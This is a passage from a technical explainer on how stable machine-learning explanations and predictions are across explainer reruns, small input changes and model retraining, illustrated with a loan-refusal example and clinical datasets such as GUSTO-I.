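The simplest remedy is a larger background dataset. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* that larger backgrounds gave more consistent SHAP values and rankings, and they suggest using the whole training set where that is computationally feasible. In Hwang and colleagues' tests on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49 per cent with 100 background records to 19 per cent with 1,600. On Diabetes, it fell to about zero with the full training set. On German Credit, 9 to 13 per cent of pairs still differed with the full training set for most sampling methods and both neural networks, because the program was still sampling combinations.

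Larger samples take a lot of computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain the 9,000 test records in Give Me Some Credit once, with only 100 background records. Yuan and colleagues recommend a small pilot run to estimate the computing time.

A lender can also choose one background dataset and keep it. This makes letters reproducible and ensures that differences in later tests don't come from a new background. The choice is still arbitrary, because another 100 records might have produced different reasons. Fixing the seed is arbitrary in the same way. The saved sample should therefore be large and representative, and the rerun test should still try other samples.

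Condensing the training data into 100 typical records by k-means clustering carries a greater risk. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced variation between runs but often moved the explanations away from those based on the full training set. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-training-set result in 89 per cent of comparisons with k-means, against 6 per cent with random samples. The k-means explanations compared applicants with a population that did not match the training data.

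More sampling is most useful when two important features are close in importance. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) describe methods that certify the top k features, or their order, at a chosen error rate α. They treat each estimated attribution as a normal variable with a known margin of error. One procedure tests whether the top feature exceeds all the others, then tests the second against those below it, and stops at the first failure. The features that pass are in the right order with probability at least 1 − α.

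An analyst can't keep sampling until an ordinary test succeeds, because every extra look at the data is another chance of a false success. Goldwasser and Hooker's SPRT-SHAP avoids this problem with a sequential test that stops when the likelihood ratio in favour of the observed order reaches (1 − β)/α, where α is the permitted rate of false certifications and β the rate of missed certifications. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the required ratio is 8. Their StableSHAP method calculates how many more samples it needs to separate the features whose order is still unclear. With α at 0.1, at least 90 per cent of reruns should return the same set of features.

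The theory assumes that errors in different attributions are independent, which isn't quite true of kernel SHAP. Goldwasser and Hooker nevertheless found the procedures slightly conservative in practice. True ties are a bigger practical problem. Income and length of credit history both contributed 0.10 to the applicant's original refusal, and no amount of sampling can rank one above the other, so the lender needs a limit on the number of samples and a rule for reporting ties. The certificate covers only sampling error. It doesn't show that the background is appropriate or that the ranking will survive retraining.

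Conti and colleagues propose a way to decide how much of a ranking to report. They explain each record 50 times and estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution. The distance between two features is one minus the ratio of the area their distributions share to the total area they cover. A ranking is "k-stable" up to the largest k for which the distance between every pair of its top k features exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose card utilisation and income have average attributions of 0.22 and 0.20, as in the retraining example. If both vary normally with a standard deviation of 0.01, the distance is 0.81, but if the standard deviation is 0.02, the distance is 0.55. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender could report the order of the two features only at the lower standard deviation.

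### Nudging the input

Once the lender knows the explainer noise, it can test robustness by making small changes to a record. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola's local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. Maximum sensitivity, from Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues, is the largest change in the explanation for any input within a given distance of the record.

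Chirag Agarwal and colleagues later objected that a change in the explanation may be justified if the model treats two similar records differently. According to Conti and colleagues, Agarwal's group proposed three relative stability measures, which compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output. Higher values of these measures mean less stability.

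In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) measure the average change in the explanation instead of the maximum. They add random noise to the input many times and convert the mean change into a score between 0 and 1, called ERI-S.

Suppose the lender separately tests two nudges to the applicant's original record. One raises her debt ratio from 3.0 to 3.2, which raises its attribution from 0.50 to 0.60. The other raises her card utilisation from 0.80 to 0.84, which raises its attribution from 0.30 to 0.34. In the table, E is the list of attributions, x is the original record, x′ is the nudged record, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. Each entry's relative change is its change divided by its original value.

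| Measure | Formula | Debt nudge | Utilisation nudge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ÷ ‖x − x′‖ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum sensitivity | max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Relative input stability | max (relative change in E ÷ relative change in x) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Relative representation stability | max (relative change in E ÷ relative change in internal representation) | – | – | Needs a model with internal layers |
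| Relative output stability | max (relative change in E ÷ change in output) | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| ERI-S | 1 ÷ (1 + mean ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖) | – | – | 1 ÷ 1.07 = 0.93 |

The measures rank the nudges differently, partly because they depend on units in different ways. For this linear model, the local Lipschitz ratio for a single feature is the size of its weight. If the lender recorded utilisation as a percentage, its weight would be 0.01 instead of 1.0 and the Lipschitz estimate would halve to 0.5, although the model would make the same decisions. Putting all the features on a common scale first avoids this. ERI-S has a similar problem with the scale of the output. If the lender multiplied its risk scores by 100, the mean change would be 7 and ERI-S would fall from 0.93 to 0.125.

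Relative input stability does not depend on these units, but it becomes very large when an attribution is close to zero. In the loan model, the ratio for one feature is the absolute value of x ÷ (x − mean). Account age, the applicant's least important feature, would score 6, twice the score of her debt ratio. Someone with almost exactly the average account age would get an enormous score even though the model is perfectly smooth.

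Trying more nudges can raise the maximum Lipschitz ratio but never lower it, so a fair comparison of two explainers uses the same number for each. When the nudges are very small, explainer noise can dominate the ratio. If an attribution varies by 0.05 between runs and the input moves by 0.01, noise alone gives a ratio of 5. An analyst can reduce this noise by using the same seed to explain the original and nudged inputs, or by averaging several runs for each input.

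Patel's age bands are a realistic small change to the input, since companies often group ages before scoring people. The banding changed the predicted class for between 0.8 and 5.8 per cent of people, depending on the bands. Between 45 and 94 per cent kept the same class but had a large change in kernel SHAP's attribution for age. The median overlap between the top three features before and after banding was still complete, so a letter listing three reasons would usually have listed the same ones.

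### Adding features to the explanation

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces the soft stability rate, which tests whether the model's prediction stays the same when features are added to those in the explanation. Jin and colleagues keep only the top features, blank out the rest and record the prediction. They then restore up to r of the missing features at random and calculate how often the prediction is unchanged. In one example, the image patches that LIME selected were enough for a model to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but adding three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

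For the loan model, average values can stand in for blanks. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose score is more than 0.78 above average. The applicant's debt ratio and card utilisation together put her 0.80 above, so these two features are enough for a refusal. Adding either her income or her credit history raises the score by 0.10, but adding only her account age lowers it to 0.75 above average and reverses the decision. Of the four ways to add at most one feature, including adding none, three preserve the refusal, so the rate is 0.75. Of the seven ways to add at most two, six preserve it, so the rate is 0.86.

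Larger models have too many combinations to list, so Jin and colleagues estimate the rate from a random sample of size

**N ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)**

which puts the estimate within ε of the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − δ. An error of 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence requires 185 samples, however many features the model has. On image models, LIME and SHAP explanations had higher rates than gradient-based ones, but on a language model that classified tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart.

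A high rate means the listed features are usually enough to support the decision, but it doesn't mean the explainer would list them again. Longer explanations also have an advantage, because one that includes every feature leaves nothing to add and automatically scores 1.

### Why robustness is not enough

The program that prints "debt ratio too high" on every refusal would have zero sensitivity and a perfect ERI-S of 1. Sengupta and colleagues tested a constant explainer like this. They measured usefulness by how much of the variation in the outcome a simple model could explain using the top-ranked features. The constant explainer's features explained none of the variation, while those from a gradient-based method with a lower ERI-S, about 0.88, explained 87 per cent.

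Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. However, a useful explanation may not always need to be robust to small changes in the input. If a decision tree splits applicants at a debt ratio of 3.1, raising the ratio from 3.0 to 3.2 can change the score sharply. SHAP values must add up to the difference between that score and the average, so they change too. Here the low robustness comes from the model, and a smoother explanation would be less faithful. Relative output stability partly accounts for this, and analysts using the other measures should report the change in prediction alongside them.

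Faithfulness scores can't replace robustness scores either. LIME's local R² measures how closely its linear model fits the original model around a record. The median R² was about 0.54 under every banding scheme Patel tried, including those where the attribution for age moved by more than the noise floor. It makes sense to first reject explainers that fail a faithfulness test, then compare the robustness of the rest. Including a constant explainer as a control shows when a measure rewards only invariance.

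### Unrealistic records

Nudges can mislead if they produce combinations of values that no real person could have. The applicant earns £40,000 and owes £120,000, so her debt ratio is 3. A test that raises her income to £42,000 and changes nothing else moves one attribution by 0.02. But the higher income would also lower her debt ratio to 2.86, which cuts that attribution by 0.07. The unrealistic nudge therefore understates the change by a factor of more than three. In other models, an unrealistic nudge can overstate the change, because a model may behave erratically on combinations of values absent from its training data.

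Explainers also create impossible records, because Kernel SHAP combines the applicant's values with those of other people and LIME varies features independently. The problem is worse when a model stores a category such as occupation as a set of yes-or-no columns, because LIME may then generate someone with two occupations or none. Patel gave the explainers a single occupation column and converted it to yes-or-no columns afterwards, and Hwang and colleagues built their tests in a similar way. Patel also did not use k-means averages as background records, since the average of two occupation codes is not an occupation.

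Drawing absent values only from plausible records improves realism but doesn't eliminate noise. On the Diabetes dataset, Hwang and colleagues found that with this approach the top feature still varied between runs for 10 per cent of people, compared with 14 per cent for ordinary kernel SHAP on the same neural network.

A developer can also exploit impossible records to disguise a biased model. Dylan Slack and colleagues built biased models that made innocuous predictions on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations hid the bias. Such a model could pass any test whose nudged records look as artificial as the explainer's. It is safer to test with changes that occur in real applications, such as rounded incomes or a card balance from a month later, to recalculate every feature that depends on them, and to include pairs of real applicants with nearly identical records.

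## Testing predictions when the training data change slightly

A lender that retrains its model has to check whether the new model would make the same decisions before comparing the reasons for them. A reason for refusal means little to an applicant if a nearly identical model would have accepted them. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, call it futile to explain individual predictions from an unstable model. This is a good argument for testing the predictions first, but it goes too far for lending, where the law requires lenders to give the reasons their actual model used.

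### Repeating the whole training recipe

The test imitates retraining on slightly different data:

1. Score every record in the reference set with the current model.
2. Make an altered copy of the training data.
3. Train a new model on the copy, repeating every step of the original recipe.
4. Score the same reference set with the new model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and store the results with a row for each person and a column for each model.

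Riley and Collins recommend building at least 200 copies of the model. The steps to repeat for each copy include choosing features, filling in missing values, tuning settings and splitting the data. In one example, they used data from 752 heart-attack patients to build a random forest, setting aside 300 patients to recalibrate its probabilities. Predictions differed by 0.045 on average between the original model and the copies, compared with 0.019 for a forest trained on all 752 patients without recalibration. A test that kept the same split in every copy would have missed some of that increase. If an analyst made some choices by hand and can't automate them, the test will probably understate the instability.

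The reference set should consist of records that none of the models trained on. Riley and Collins score the training records themselves, which is convenient when there are few patients. But a flexible model may partly memorise its training records, so a person's predicted risk can change just because some copies of the training data include that person and others don't. This doesn't happen with new applicants, who are in none of the copies.

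### Choosing the alteration

| Alteration | What it imitates | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap: draw as many records as the original has, with replacement | Another sample of the same size from the same population | Outliers can appear several times in a small dataset |
| Remove one record | A customer who never applied, or whose data the lender deletes | Finding the most influential record takes many training runs |
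| Remove a few per cent at random | Lost files or failed quality checks | Real losses are rarely random |
| Add small random noise | Rounding and measurement errors | Can create impossible records |
| Correct some labels | Defaults that the lender recorded late or wrongly | Needs real corrections or an estimate of the error rate |
| Drop the oldest month | A rolling training window | Mixes chance variation with drift |
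| Change only the random seed | Nothing; this is the control | Shows no variation if training is deterministic |

The bootstrap changes the data more than it may seem to. A given record has a (1 − 1/N)ᴺ chance of never appearing in a copy, or about 37 per cent when the number of records N is large. Each copy therefore contains about 63 per cent of the original records, and two copies share about 40 per cent of them, as Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) point out in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*. By comparison, a lender that trains on three years of applications and replaces the oldest month changes less than 3 per cent of its data.

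A bootstrap test shows how much a decision depends on which applicants happened to be in the training data. It can't show the effect of a change in the economy, because every resampled copy of the data comes from the same period, so it is a poor way to predict what next month's update will do. Dropping the oldest month of data and adding the newest is a better way to test a scheduled update.

The seed-only control is necessary because many training programs use random numbers, so two runs on identical data can give different models. A neural network, for example, usually starts with random weights and processes the records in random order. The lender should train a set of models on the unaltered data, changing only the seed. If these models' predictions vary as much as those of the models trained on the altered copies, the alteration isn't the main cause of the variation.

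### Measuring the change for one person

Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a default risk of 0.50 or more. The original model gives another applicant a risk of 0.49, so the lender accepts him. Five retrained models give him risks of 0.48, 0.53, 0.44, 0.57 and 0.51. In the table, p is the risk from the original model, p_b is the risk from retrained model b, and B is the number of retrained models.

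| Metric | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation | Σ\|p_b − p\| ÷ B | 0.04 |
| Width of the prediction interval | 97.5th percentile of p_b − 2.5th percentile | 0.13, using the full range because there are only five values |
| Decision flip rate | Retrained models that reverse the original decision ÷ B | 3/5 = 60% |
| Pairwise flip rate | Pairs of retrained models that disagree ÷ all pairs | 6/10 = 60% |

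The five deviations are 0.01, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.02, so their mean is 0.04. Three of the five models would refuse this applicant, but the same mean deviation would be harmless for someone with a risk of 0.20. Someone with a risk of 0.80 could have a much larger deviation and still get the same decision from every model.

The two flip rates are equal here by coincidence. If all five retrained risks had been above 0.50, the flip rate against the original would have been 100 per cent and the pairwise rate zero. With many models, the pairwise rate peaks at about 50 per cent, when the models are split evenly between approval and refusal. A lender planning an update needs the rate against the original, as it does when comparing explanations.

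Five models are also too few to estimate a flip rate reliably. The standard error of a flip rate f estimated from B models is √(f(1 − f)/B). For a flip rate of 60 per cent, this is 22 percentage points with five models and 3.5 with 200.

### Instability plots for clinical models

Riley and Collins demonstrate their plots on GUSTO-I, a dataset of 40,830 heart-attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. The prediction instability plot has each patient's original risk on the horizontal axis and the risks from all the retrained models on the vertical axis. A stable model produces a narrow band along the diagonal. Two curves mark the middle 95 per cent of the retrained risks. Riley and Collins call the range between them a stability interval, not a confidence interval, because it describes how much predictions from the same training recipe vary and may not contain the patient's true risk.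 Companion plots show each patient's mean absolute deviation and flip rate against the original risk.

A logistic regression using seven predictors had an average deviation of 0.0027 when trained on all 40,830 patients, and about 0.03 when trained on a random subset of 300, of whom 21 died. The second average is small partly because most patients had a low risk, which limited how far their predictions could fall. The plot shows that someone with an original risk of 0.5 could receive a prediction anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8.

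Standard remedies for small samples help only partly. The lasso is a form of regression that shrinks the weights and drops some predictors. When Riley and Collins tested it on 752 patients with 27 candidate predictors, 20 of them random noise, it cut the average deviation from 0.038 to 0.029. But patients with an original risk of 0.3 still had risks between about 0.1 and 0.6 when the model was retrained. Model settings can matter more. With seven predictors and the same number of patients, a random forest with trees of unlimited depth had an average deviation of 0.047. Limiting the trees to a depth of three cut it to 0.019, the same as for the lasso with seven predictors. Some of the deep forest's instability may reflect memorisation, since Riley and Collins tested it on the same patients they used to train it.

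Meeting a minimum sample size doesn't guarantee stable individual predictions either. In one simulation, the 385 people required by a standard calculation were enough to stabilise the average risk, but individual risks still varied widely. Stability can also differ between groups, which an overall average can hide. In one GUSTO-I model, the average deviation was 0.027 for women and 0.017 for men, which Riley and Collins think may be due to women's slightly higher predicted risks. A lender should make the same comparison for groups with few records in its training data.

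### Why accuracy can hide the changes

Analysts often judge clinical models by the c-statistic. Among all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it is the share in which the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who died. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, trained a lasso model on 500 GUSTO-I patients and repeated the training on 500 bootstrap copies. The c-statistic stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95 per cent of the copies. Yet a patient with an original risk of 0.2 could receive a risk from about 0 to 0.8. With the full dataset, the range was 0.15 to 0.25.

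Accuracy can stay almost the same while many predictions change, because corrected errors offset new ones. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90 and 91 per cent, whose churn, the share of cases on which they disagree, can be anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent. Among 1,000 applicants, the better model might correct 10 of the other's 100 errors and change nothing else. Or it might correct all 100 and make 90 new errors, which changes 190 decisions for the same gain in accuracy.

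Real models with similar accuracy can still disagree on many predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka trained pairs of neural networks on separate bootstrap samples of each of nine chemistry datasets. Depending on the dataset, the two networks differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points but disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8 per cent of test cases. The dataset with the most disagreement had an accuracy difference of only 1.5 points.

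Changing the modelling technique can have a similar effect even when the training data stay the same. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared models for detecting blood clots in the leg. Three separated patients with and without clots equally well, but for one patient, two forms of logistic regression gave risks of 0.011 and 0.028, on either side of the 0.02 cut-off.

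Some of this instability doesn't affect decisions. Riley and colleagues point out that if doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 0.1, they will treat a patient whether the prediction is 0.3 or 0.9. But in their model trained on 500 patients, some people with an original predicted risk of 0.2 had a 15 to 20 per cent chance of falling below 0.1 in a retrained model.

### Separating the data from the seed

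Miller and Blume (2026) ran both the seed-only control and a test on new samples in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*. They simulated a population with five features, two of them pure noise, and trained each type of model 100 times on 500 or 5,000 records. They scored the same 10,000 people with every model. The table gives their results for people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the cut-off of about 0.53. The flip rates are pairwise.

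| Model | Training records | Interval width: new data | Interval width: new seed only | Flip rate: new data | Flip rate: new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 500 | 0.260 | 0 | 30.4% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, random training order | 500 | 0.240 | 0.083 | 27.5% | 5.9% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 500 | 0.491 | 0.137 | 39.8% | 6.2% |
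| Logistic regression, deterministic training | 5,000 | 0.081 | 0 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, random training order | 5,000 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 5,000 | 0.154 | 0.093 | 15.5% | 6.9% |

Average accuracy was similar for every model type, so it would not have revealed these differences. It was between 72.4 and 73.8 per cent with 500 training records and about 74 per cent with 5,000. But at both training sizes, the neural network's intervals were nearly twice as wide as those of the deterministic logistic regression.

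Miller and Blume say that changing the seed alone causes instability comparable to that from resampling the data. Their figures support this better for large samples than for small ones. Assuming variance is roughly proportional to the square of the interval width, the variance from the seed was about 8 per cent of the variance from new data at 500 records and 36 per cent at 5,000. The share rose because more data reduced the effect of sampling much faster than the effect of the seed.

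With 5,000 records, the logistic regression with a random training order varied almost as much between seeds as between samples, while the deterministic version didn't vary between seeds. The lender could therefore remove this source of instability by changing the training algorithm while keeping the same type of model.

On GUSTO-I, predictions again varied more for the neural networks than for logistic regression. The widest intervals were for high-risk patients, whose predicted risk was well above the cut-off of about 0.07, so much of that variation did not change decisions. A lender should therefore plot both interval width and flip rate across the whole range of risk.

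### Removing one person from the training data

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, study the smallest possible deletion. They argue that a decision is arbitrary, and so may be unfair, if it depends on whether one unrelated person was in the training data. For a person x, they define leave-one-out unfairness as

**LUF(x) = max over i and k of |P(model trained on S gives x class k) − P(model trained on S without record i gives x class k)|**

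where S is the training data and the probabilities cover any randomness in training. Black and Fredrikson fixed the seed and turned off other sources of randomness, so the measure was 1 if removing any tested record changed the person's prediction and 0 otherwise. Training a model without each record in turn would have taken too long, so on most datasets they tested 100 randomly chosen removals.

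In one case, a neural network trained on US census data predicted, with a confidence of 0.87, that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree earned more than $50,000. Retraining the network without the record of a 39-year-old man with an 11th-grade education reversed that prediction. About 2 per cent of all predictions, 603 in total, also changed.

At least one of the 100 removals reversed the prediction for about 10 per cent of people in the census data and 7 per cent in German Credit. These are worst-case figures, so they overstate the effect of a typical removal and can only rise as the analyst tests more removals. Black and Fredrikson found no reliable link between the share of people affected and a model's accuracy or the size of the dataset.

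Linear models were far more stable. On the two financial datasets, removals changed their predictions only when the predicted probability was between 40 and 60 per cent, but also reversed some of the neural networks' confident predictions. The linear models lost almost no accuracy, with 74.5 per cent against 75.0 on German Credit and 84.0 against 84.2 on the census data.

Changing only the seed affected roughly the same share of people as removing a record did, somewhat more on German Credit and somewhat less on the census data. Removing a record can also change how the program groups the remaining records during training, much as a new seed does. So the man's record may have contained no particular information about the woman. Her prediction was probably sensitive to almost any change in training, which is still a good reason not to rely on it.

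### Making predictions more stable

More training data, simpler models and averaging can all reduce disagreement between retrained models. Bagging trains several models on separate bootstrap samples of the training data and averages their predictions. In Prastalo and Jablonka's tests, bagging five networks cut disagreement by 40 to 54 per cent without reducing accuracy. Averaging five networks that differed only in their random seeds did not reduce disagreement consistently, because all five had learned from the same sample.

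Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, try to get a similar benefit from a single network. They first train 200 networks on bootstrap copies. They then train a final network on the original data, with a penalty for disagreeing with the others:

**loss = prediction error + (λ/N) × Σᵢ mean over b of |log f_b(xᵢ) − log f(xᵢ)|**

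Here f is the final network, f_b is a network trained on bootstrap copy b, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step uses 100 of the 200 networks. Because the penalty uses logarithms, it depends on relative differences. Predicted risks of 0.01 and 0.02 give a penalty of 0.69, while 0.49 and 0.51 give only 0.04, even though the second difference could reverse a decision at a cut-off of 0.50.

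Matijevic and Yau measured how far each network's predictions were from the median of the bootstrap networks. They counted a deviation as significant if fewer than 5 per cent of the bootstrap predictions for that patient were as far from the median.

| Dataset | Patients | Mean deviation: standard | Mean deviation: regularised | Significant deviations: standard | Significant deviations: regularised |
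|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUSTO-I | 40,830 | 0.059 | 0.019 | 87.06% | 13.89% |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 4,434 | 0.088 | 0.057 | 55.04% | 21.35% |
| SUPPORT (seriously ill hospital patients) | 9,103 | 0.0923 | 0.0712 | 57.71% | 40.21% |

The regularised networks separated patients with and without the outcome about as well as the standard ones. On the SUPPORT dataset, however, two in five predictions still deviated significantly even with regularisation. The two networks' SHAP values on that dataset had a correlation of only 0.53, so the added stability came with noticeably different explanations.

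The standard networks' figures are oddly high. If a standard network differed from the bootstrap networks only by chance, about 5 per cent of its predictions should deviate significantly on average. The rate in Matijevic and Yau's simulated data was close to this, at 6.12 per cent. A figure of 87 per cent probably reflects either an unlucky training run that shifted most predictions together or a systematic difference between the standard and bootstrap networks. The measure also favours the new method, because the penalty pulls predictions towards the median used as the benchmark. A more direct test would repeat the entire regularised training procedure on new samples and compare the resulting networks.

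Bagging all 200 networks gave the most stable predictions, with almost no significant deviations. Matijevic and Yau still prefer the regularised network because the bagged networks used the predictors differently. On Framingham, the two blood-pressure readings ranked as the most important features in one network and last in some others. An analyst can average the networks' attributions, but the average may not describe how any one of them works. Both methods require 200 preliminary training runs, but the regularised version leaves the lender with only one network to run and explain.

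A lender that can't do this many runs can still find many of the fragile decisions. Prastalo and Jablonka retrained each model only once more and ranked the test cases by how much their predictions changed. Reviewing the top 30 per cent caught between 58 and 100 per cent of the cases whose predicted class flipped, depending on the dataset. On every dataset, this worked better than choosing the cases where the original model's predictions were least certain.

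## Testing feature attributions when the training data change slightly

Every retrained model may refuse the same applicant, yet each may do so for different reasons. A lender can check this by adding explanations to the retraining test it already runs on its predictions:

1. Save a reference set of records that none of the models trained on, together with the background dataset and the explainer's settings.
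2. Explain each record several times with the current model, changing only the explainer's seed.
3. Retrain the model on altered copies of the data, repeating the whole training recipe each time.
4. Explain each record again with every new model, using the saved background and settings.
5. Separate the records whose decision flipped from those whose decision held.
6. Compare the change between models with the variation between reruns of one model.

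If the lender plans to refresh its background at the next update, it can test that change separately.

Explainer noise adds to the distance between two models' explanations. If the noise is independent from run to run, the squared Euclidean distances add up, so

**change due to retraining = √(mean squared distance between models − mean squared distance between reruns)**

Suppose the typical distance is 0.05 between models and 0.03 between reruns. The change due to retraining is then √(0.0025 − 0.0009), or 0.04. Subtracting 0.03 from 0.05 directly would give 0.02, which is too small. If the new model's explanations are noisier than the old one's, the lender should use the average of the two models' squared rerun distances. The formula also requires different seeds for the two models, because with shared seeds the subtraction would remove too much. No such formula exists for top-k overlap,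 so the lender should report the overlap between models alongside the overlap between reruns.

Step 5 matters because an applicant's explanation should change when the decision does. The applicant's original score was 0.95 above average, and the lender refuses anyone more than 0.78 above. If a retrained model scores her only 0.60 above average, the lender accepts her, and the sum of her SHAP values must fall by 0.35. The worrying cases are applicants whom the lender would refuse under both models, but with different explanations.

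### From a data shift to a new explanation

Meyer and colleagues analyzed how much explanations can change when a neural network is retrained on slightly different data. They studied the plain gradient, which scores each feature by how fast the model's output changes as that feature increases. They first bound how far a small change in the data can move the network's weights, then how much a small change in the weights can alter the gradients.

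For the first step, Meyer and colleagues prove that

**‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L × d ÷ γ) + C**

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights before and after retraining, and d is the distance between the two datasets after pairing their records as closely as possible. L measures how sharply the training loss can change when a record changes, and γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. C is a constant, usually small, that accounts for a difference in how well the two networks fit their data.

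Moving the records by d raises the old network's loss by at most L × d. The penalty makes the loss bowl-shaped, so weights at a distance r from the new optimum have a loss at least γr² above the minimum. Leaving C aside, r² therefore can't exceed L × d ÷ γ. A dataset shift four times as large doubles the bound on r, and weight decay ten times as strong cuts it by a factor of about three.

The second step is

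**mean change in gradient ≤ S × ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖, where S ≤ mean ‖θ‖ + β × mean φ(θ)**

S is the sensitivity of the gradients to the weights. The path norm φ combines the products of the weights along every route from an input to the output. β is the maximum curvature of the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. ReLU, a common activation function, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it has a sharp corner at zero. Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU, and a lower β makes its curve gentler. Weight decay helps in both steps because it keeps the old and new weights closer together and makes them smaller.

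The bounds rest on strong assumptions. The first step requires a loss that is quadratic near its minimum and a training program that always finds a unique minimum, but the loss of a real network has many minima. The formula for S covers only networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and independent, normally distributed inputs. Meyer and colleagues present the bounds as a guide to which choices should help, not as numerical estimates, and they note that explanations can be stable even when the assumptions fail.

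### Retraining networks on three datasets

They then tested the predictions on networks with five layers of 50 units, using three datasets:

- WHO: 2,928 records with 18 features, for predicting whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median
- HELOC: 9,871 loan applications with 23 features
- Adult: 32,561 people with six features, for predicting an income above $50,000

For HELOC and Adult, they added random noise to every training record. For WHO, they used a real change over time, training first on pre-2012 data and then on all years. They ran ten trials of each experiment, and each noise trial compared one original network with ten retrained ones. The retrained networks started from the same random weights as the original, which removes one source of variation that a lender might face in practice.

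The table gives the WHO results for networks retrained from scratch. The softplus networks had a weight decay of 0.001. The last two columns give signed-set agreement, the share of records whose top features and their signs all stayed the same.

| Network | Accuracy before retraining | Change in weights | Change in gradient | Agreement: plain gradients | Agreement: kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
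| ReLU, no weight decay | 93.3% | 3.97 | 0.295 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 93.9% | 3.50 | 0.150 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 93.4% | 1.79 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 92.9% | 2.60 | 0.102 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 91.5% | 1.97 | 0.076 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The theory correctly predicted the direction of these effects, which accuracy would not have revealed. But the change in gradient exaggerates the benefit of weight decay. The strongest weight decay cut that change by 99 per cent, while agreement on the top features rose only from 0.19 to 0.30, and most records still had a different set of signed reasons after retraining. Weight decay shrinks the gradients, so the distance between them would fall even if the ranking of features changed just as often.

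The choice of explainer made a much larger difference. These figures are signed-set agreement for the top five features, for ReLU networks with a weight decay of 0.001 and, on HELOC and Adult, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Explainer | WHO | HELOC | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3% | 1% | 38% |
| LIME | 6% | 7% | 84% |
| Kernel SHAP | 5% | 9% | 32% |
| SmoothGrad | 90% | 90% | 94% |

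The HELOC attributions changed less than the 1 per cent figure suggests, since on average 55 per cent of the top five features stayed in the list with the same sign. The Adult scores are higher partly because that dataset has only six features.

The figures for LIME and kernel SHAP include some variation unrelated to retraining, because Meyer and colleagues did not subtract explainer noise. They attribute much of LIME's instability to the number of samples it used. Plain gradients need no sampling, so their low scores come entirely from the networks.

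### Changing how the network trains

Meyer and colleagues recommend that developers who want stable explanations use softplus with the lowest possible β and the strongest weight decay that does not reduce accuracy. The WHO results suggest checking accuracy when choosing β too, since the network with the most stable gradient rankings was the least accurate.

They also recommend fine-tuning, which continues training the existing network on the new data instead of starting again. On WHO, with ReLU and a weight decay of 0.001, the weights changed by 1.53 with fine-tuning and 3.50 with retraining. The gradients differed much less between the two methods, changing by 0.122 with fine-tuning and 0.150 with retraining. Fine-tuning also carries over any arbitrary choices in the first network. It keeps the lender's reasons consistent over time, but another network trained on the same data might still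 give different reasons.

Lower learning rates, larger batches and shorter training also made gradients more stable. The shared starting weights probably explain some of this, because two networks that have moved only a little from the same point will be similar. A lender that starts each retraining from new random weights may not get the same benefit.

Later work supports the importance of curvature and weight size, though for changes to the input rather than retraining. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows that in a single-layer network, the two limit how far gradient attributions move. It concludes that researchers should change how models train before designing new explainers.

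### Is SmoothGrad better or only smoother?

SmoothGrad smooths the explanation without changing the model. It adds random noise to many copies of a record, calculates the gradient for each copy and averages the results.

Suppose the debt ratio has no effect on a loan model's score up to 3.0, and the score rises by one point per unit above that. After retraining, the rise starts at 3.1. For an applicant with a ratio of 3.05, the plain gradient for debt falls from 1 to 0. If SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average gradient falls only from about 0.54 to 0.46. The smoothed explanation is much more stable, and it describes both models reasonably well across applicants like her. But it doesn't describe either model at her exact ratio, where a slight increase raises the score in the first model and has no effect in the second.

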